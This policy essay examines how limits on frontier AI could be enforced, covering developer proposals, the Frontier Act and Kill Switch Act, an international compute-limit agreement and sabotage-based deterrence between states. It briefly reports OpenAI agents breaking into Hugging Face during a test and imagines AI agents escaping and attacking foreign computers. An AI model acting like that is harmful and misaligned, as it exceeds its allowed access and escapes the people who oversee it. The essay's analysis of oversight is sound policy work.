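Even with an exemption from antitrust law, developers would have to punish a defector at their own expense. A government could take over that job. It can fine a company or halt its training even if the company never signed a pledge, and taxpayers pay for the inspectors and the courts. A law can also reassure a developer that races only because it expects the others to, since the same rule would bind them all. This argument for government enforcement is much more convincing for a group of American companies than for a group of American and Chinese ones, which share no government.

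### What two developers asked for

On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published proposals for limiting AI. Amodei argued that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), and he wanted Congress to make such commitments compulsory. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

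1. Companies would assess a new model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or testers that the government has approved, would test and audit models. The authorities could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
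3. Independent evaluators would have access close to an employee's.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the agency could extend the wait.
5. The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

The power over training goes further than Amodei's request a few months earlier. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and called for a regulator that could block or reverse their release. That rule would have left a developer free to use an unreleased model to build a stronger one.

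OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as developers proved that their safeguards worked. Amodei's fifth principle similarly requires a developer to show that it can control one level of capability before it moves to the next. But Amodei would give a public authority the power to halt training, while Altman and Brockman named nobody to enforce their limits. Without an enforcer, companies might adopt the limits as a shared standard, but nobody could use the proposal to stop a company that ignored them.

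thezvi supported Amodei's principles but doubted that the risk reports and audits would have teeth. Somebody has to decide whether a report is good enough, and he thought that xAI or Meta could satisfy the wording of almost any requirement without taking it seriously. He added that Anthropic itself had written one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another as its real policy. On this point the waiting period is the strongest of the five principles. An inspector can check whether 60 days have passed much more easily than whether a risk is unacceptable.

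Other critics thought the approach too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In September he and Senator Bernie Sanders had announced plans for a bill that would permanently stop companies from building superintelligence.

### The Frontier Act and the kill switch

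Congress already had a bill that would create some of these powers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in the House in July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026). A new under secretary of commerce would license private organisations to audit these developers. Government auditors would report every year on whether those organisations remained independent of the AI industry.

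*Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, gives the penalty as up to 1 million dollars per violation per day. That would be a small burden for a leading developer. A company with revenue of 50 billion dollars a year takes in about 137 million a day, so the fine for one continuing violation would be less than 1 per cent of its revenue. However, state attorneys general could also sue under the bill if their states opted in, so a lenient federal administration could not excuse a defector entirely.

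The more serious threat is an emergency order. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Such an order can deny a defector the prize itself, which a pledge has to do to deter defection when the prize is very large. But it depends on one official and may come late. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill would classify a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, but would allow the government to act only on large events.

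Another weakness, according to *The Frontier Act barely creates its implementing office*, is that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers found ways to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, those models could fall outside the law.

A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports fines of up to 20 million dollars a day for defying an emergency order. Ninety days of defiance could bring fines of up to 1.8 billion dollars, enough to deter a company expecting to gain 1 billion but not one expecting to gain 10 billion.

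The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that attack. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others, and the agents used a model that OpenAI had not released. It also excludes incidents during structured tests, and the attack began inside a test.

Neither bill had become law by late November, and the Frontier Act was changing. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding some obligations of their own. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, but she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

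### A government that does not want to punish

A law against racing is of little use if the government wants its companies to race. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, President Trump dismissed regulation that would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also said the government already had enough power to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which suggested that he would not sign new rules. The voluntary White House accord he signed later that month gave nobody the power to stop a developer.

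The November elections made a bill more likely to pass, but the president could still veto it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill, an override would still need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

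Trump's strongest argument is that China could overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. This is the same argument for racing, applied to countries instead of companies. A law that binds every American developer removes their fear of losing to each other, but not their fear of losing to a Chinese developer.

How quickly China would catch up depends partly on how much its developers rely on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans. They train their models on the answers of American ones, copy methods that have already worked, and pick up ideas from published research or espionage. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy.

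In an invented example, Chinese developers are seven months behind when American developers slow to half speed. If the Chinese developers continue at full speed, they catch up in 14 months. If they slow to three-quarters of their former speed because they have less to copy, they need 28 months.

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on automated AI research would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. Delaying the release of finished models would use up even less, because Chinese developers would have to wait for them too. On this view, the United States could regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China. A long halt would still be unsafe, because Chinese developers could learn to lead, particularly if they obtained more chips.

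In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrated it. A country slightly ahead in AI models still needs factories, energy, allies and armed forces to dominate anyone. This weakens the case for racing for a few months' advantage, unless automated AI research would quickly widen a small lead.

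### What an agreement between states would look like

The most complete plan for a halt enforced by states is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else might catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused. They therefore propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would eventually include nearly every state.

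Members would take on these duties:

1. They would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. Training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would be unrestricted.
2. They would find the existing AI chips by combining sales records, intelligence, electricity use, inspections and reports from whistleblowers. They would also track new chips through the small number of companies that make them.
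3. They would keep any group of more than 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, which together sold for about 500,000 dollars in 2025, in monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later do some of their work.
4. They would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to check.

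States outside the coalition would face increasing pressure:

1. The coalition would first offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.
2. It would withhold AI chips, and what is needed to make them, from states that stayed out.
3. It could then impose economic sanctions and visa bans.
4. If a project still threatened to produce superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt it.

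The limit is set as low as 16 chips so that a cheat would need either a long time or a much larger group of chips, which would be harder to hide. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the level that requires monitoring and two years to reach the banned level. The ban starts at a hundredth of the computing power that would bring a developer under the Frontier Act. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the amount the ban permits.

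This plan goes beyond what most alliances promise. Members would enforce the rule on one another, as in collective security, and also on states that had never accepted it. The early steps could work well because few countries can make advanced chips, and a state cut off from all of them would struggle to train a frontier model. These steps would work less well over time if better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed, so the plan restricts research too. Research limits would be much harder to verify than chip limits, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily tell what researchers have worked out.

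The agreement is weakest when the defector is the United States or China. They would be the first two members of the council that governs it, so if either broke the agreement, half the original council would be in breach. Each could use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other, and Scher and colleagues want the agreement to support this. But a sanction that would stop a smaller state might only start a trade war between the United States and China.

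Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt their plan. They also acknowledge that the plan would give up some benefits of AI, surrender the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They think it is worth these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller could reasonably prefer to slow the race rather than halt it.

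### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a way to deter a state without a joint pledge. The paper calls it mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state seems close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, a rival can disable the project. The rival might start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centres or the power stations that supply them. A state that expects this has little reason to try to build such an AI.

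The idea avoids the free-riding that weakens most pledges. China would have so much to lose from an American bid for dominance that it would not need to persuade anyone else to punish it. A successful attack would also put dominance out of reach, at least for a while, rather than impose a penalty that the winner could absorb. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought states were already in roughly this position. They suggested making it more stable by warning rivals in advance which steps would follow, building data centres far from cities, and letting outsiders inspect them.

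The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected that rivals might not be able to tell when to act, because a breakthrough, unlike a missile launch, can happen unnoticed inside an ordinary data centre. A state may act too late if it waits for proof, or attack a harmless project if it acts on suspicion. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never required perfect information. A government that thinks its project might be detected and sabotaged already has a reason to be cautious, and large projects employ many people who can leak or spy.

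The threat's credibility depends heavily on the risk that carrying it out would start a war. Suppose a state would lose 100 points if a rival's project succeeded. Bombing the project would prevent this, but would carry a 10 per cent chance of a war in which the state would lose 300 points. The state should bomb only if it thinks the project has more than a 30 per cent chance of succeeding. If covert sabotage worked equally well and carried a 1 per cent chance of the same war, it would be justified whenever the project's chance of success was above 3 per cent. Threats of milder action are therefore easier to believe, but milder action is also more likely to delay the project only briefly.

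Attempts to stop nuclear programmes suggest this difficulty is real. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger secret effort to build a bomb. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Iraq was much weaker than the United States or China is now. An attack by one nuclear power on another would be far more dangerous, though fear of a rival's AI might make a government more willing to take that risk.

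An agreement could still be useful if the two countries were prepared to sabotage each other's projects. A known limit on training would give both sides a clearer threshold for acting than a general suspicion that the other was seeking dominance, and inspectors could prevent some false alarms. If the countries relied on sabotage alone, each would have a reason to hide or fortify its projects, which would make the other more nervous.

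### Rules made before China arrives

The American companies' pledges of autumn 2026 did not include Chinese developers, and Amodei's plan would approach China only after democratic countries had settled their own standards. According to InfoCom, he wants the United States in the meantime to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to stop people in China from remotely using data centres outside the country.

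China's government has objected to arrangements of this kind. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global cooperation organisation instead. The objection serves China's interests, since China would benefit from easier access to chips, but the plan does have a real weakness. A country that had no part in writing the rules may suspect that they are meant to keep it behind, especially if the same governments are restricting its supplies.

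Something similar happened with nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers and required other members to do without one. India called this discriminatory, refused to sign, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. But most countries did join, so an unequal agreement can still attract members if they gain enough from it. The MIRI plan avoids the problem for China by making it a founder, but India or France could raise the same complaint against the two founders.

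Amodei defends export controls as a way to preserve the lead that gives American companies room to be careful. Beijing could see the same controls as preparation for dominance. This is the security dilemma again, and on Kydd's argument the United States could ease it only with a real concession, such as giving up some of its advantage in chips. But if China were itself seeking dominance, that concession would help it.

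In early December the American government had not settled on an approach to technology controls on China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, described a choice between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them strictly, but called a middle path more likely than either. Enforcement had become a political issue after allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, had helped supply China with restricted chips. Lau and colleagues reported a bipartisan push to include stricter controls in the year-end defence bill.

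During Xi Jinping's visit in September, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November, but neither commits either country to slow down. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei praised the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation. Senator Maria Cantwell had also called for a secure line like the Cold War "red phone", according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Such a line could matter a great deal if a swarm of American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, because Beijing would otherwise have to guess whether the attack was deliberate.

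### The same problem with fewer actors

If governments enforced the pledge, fewer actors would have to keep a promise. Suppose that six developers in two countries each have a 10 per cent chance of defecting in a given year, so the chance that at least one defects is about 47 per cent. If each government could fully control its own developers, and each government had a 10 per cent chance of defecting, the figure would fall to 19 per cent. But a government that defected could release all its developers from the pledge at once, so the breach might be much larger.

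States can also watch and punish one another better than companies can. They have satellites, spies and customs officers, and no court will treat their joint sanctions as an illegal boycott by competitors. A united America and China could probably enforce a limit on AI against most countries. But one of the Kupchans' conditions for collective security is that the other states together can overwhelm any single member, and that condition would not be met if either America or China defected.

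A deal between the two would therefore be a conditional restraint pledge like the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, not a coalition like the one that freed Kuwait. That treaty worked for years between governments that had long distrusted each other, but the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a missile the treaty banned. American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which had been building such missiles.
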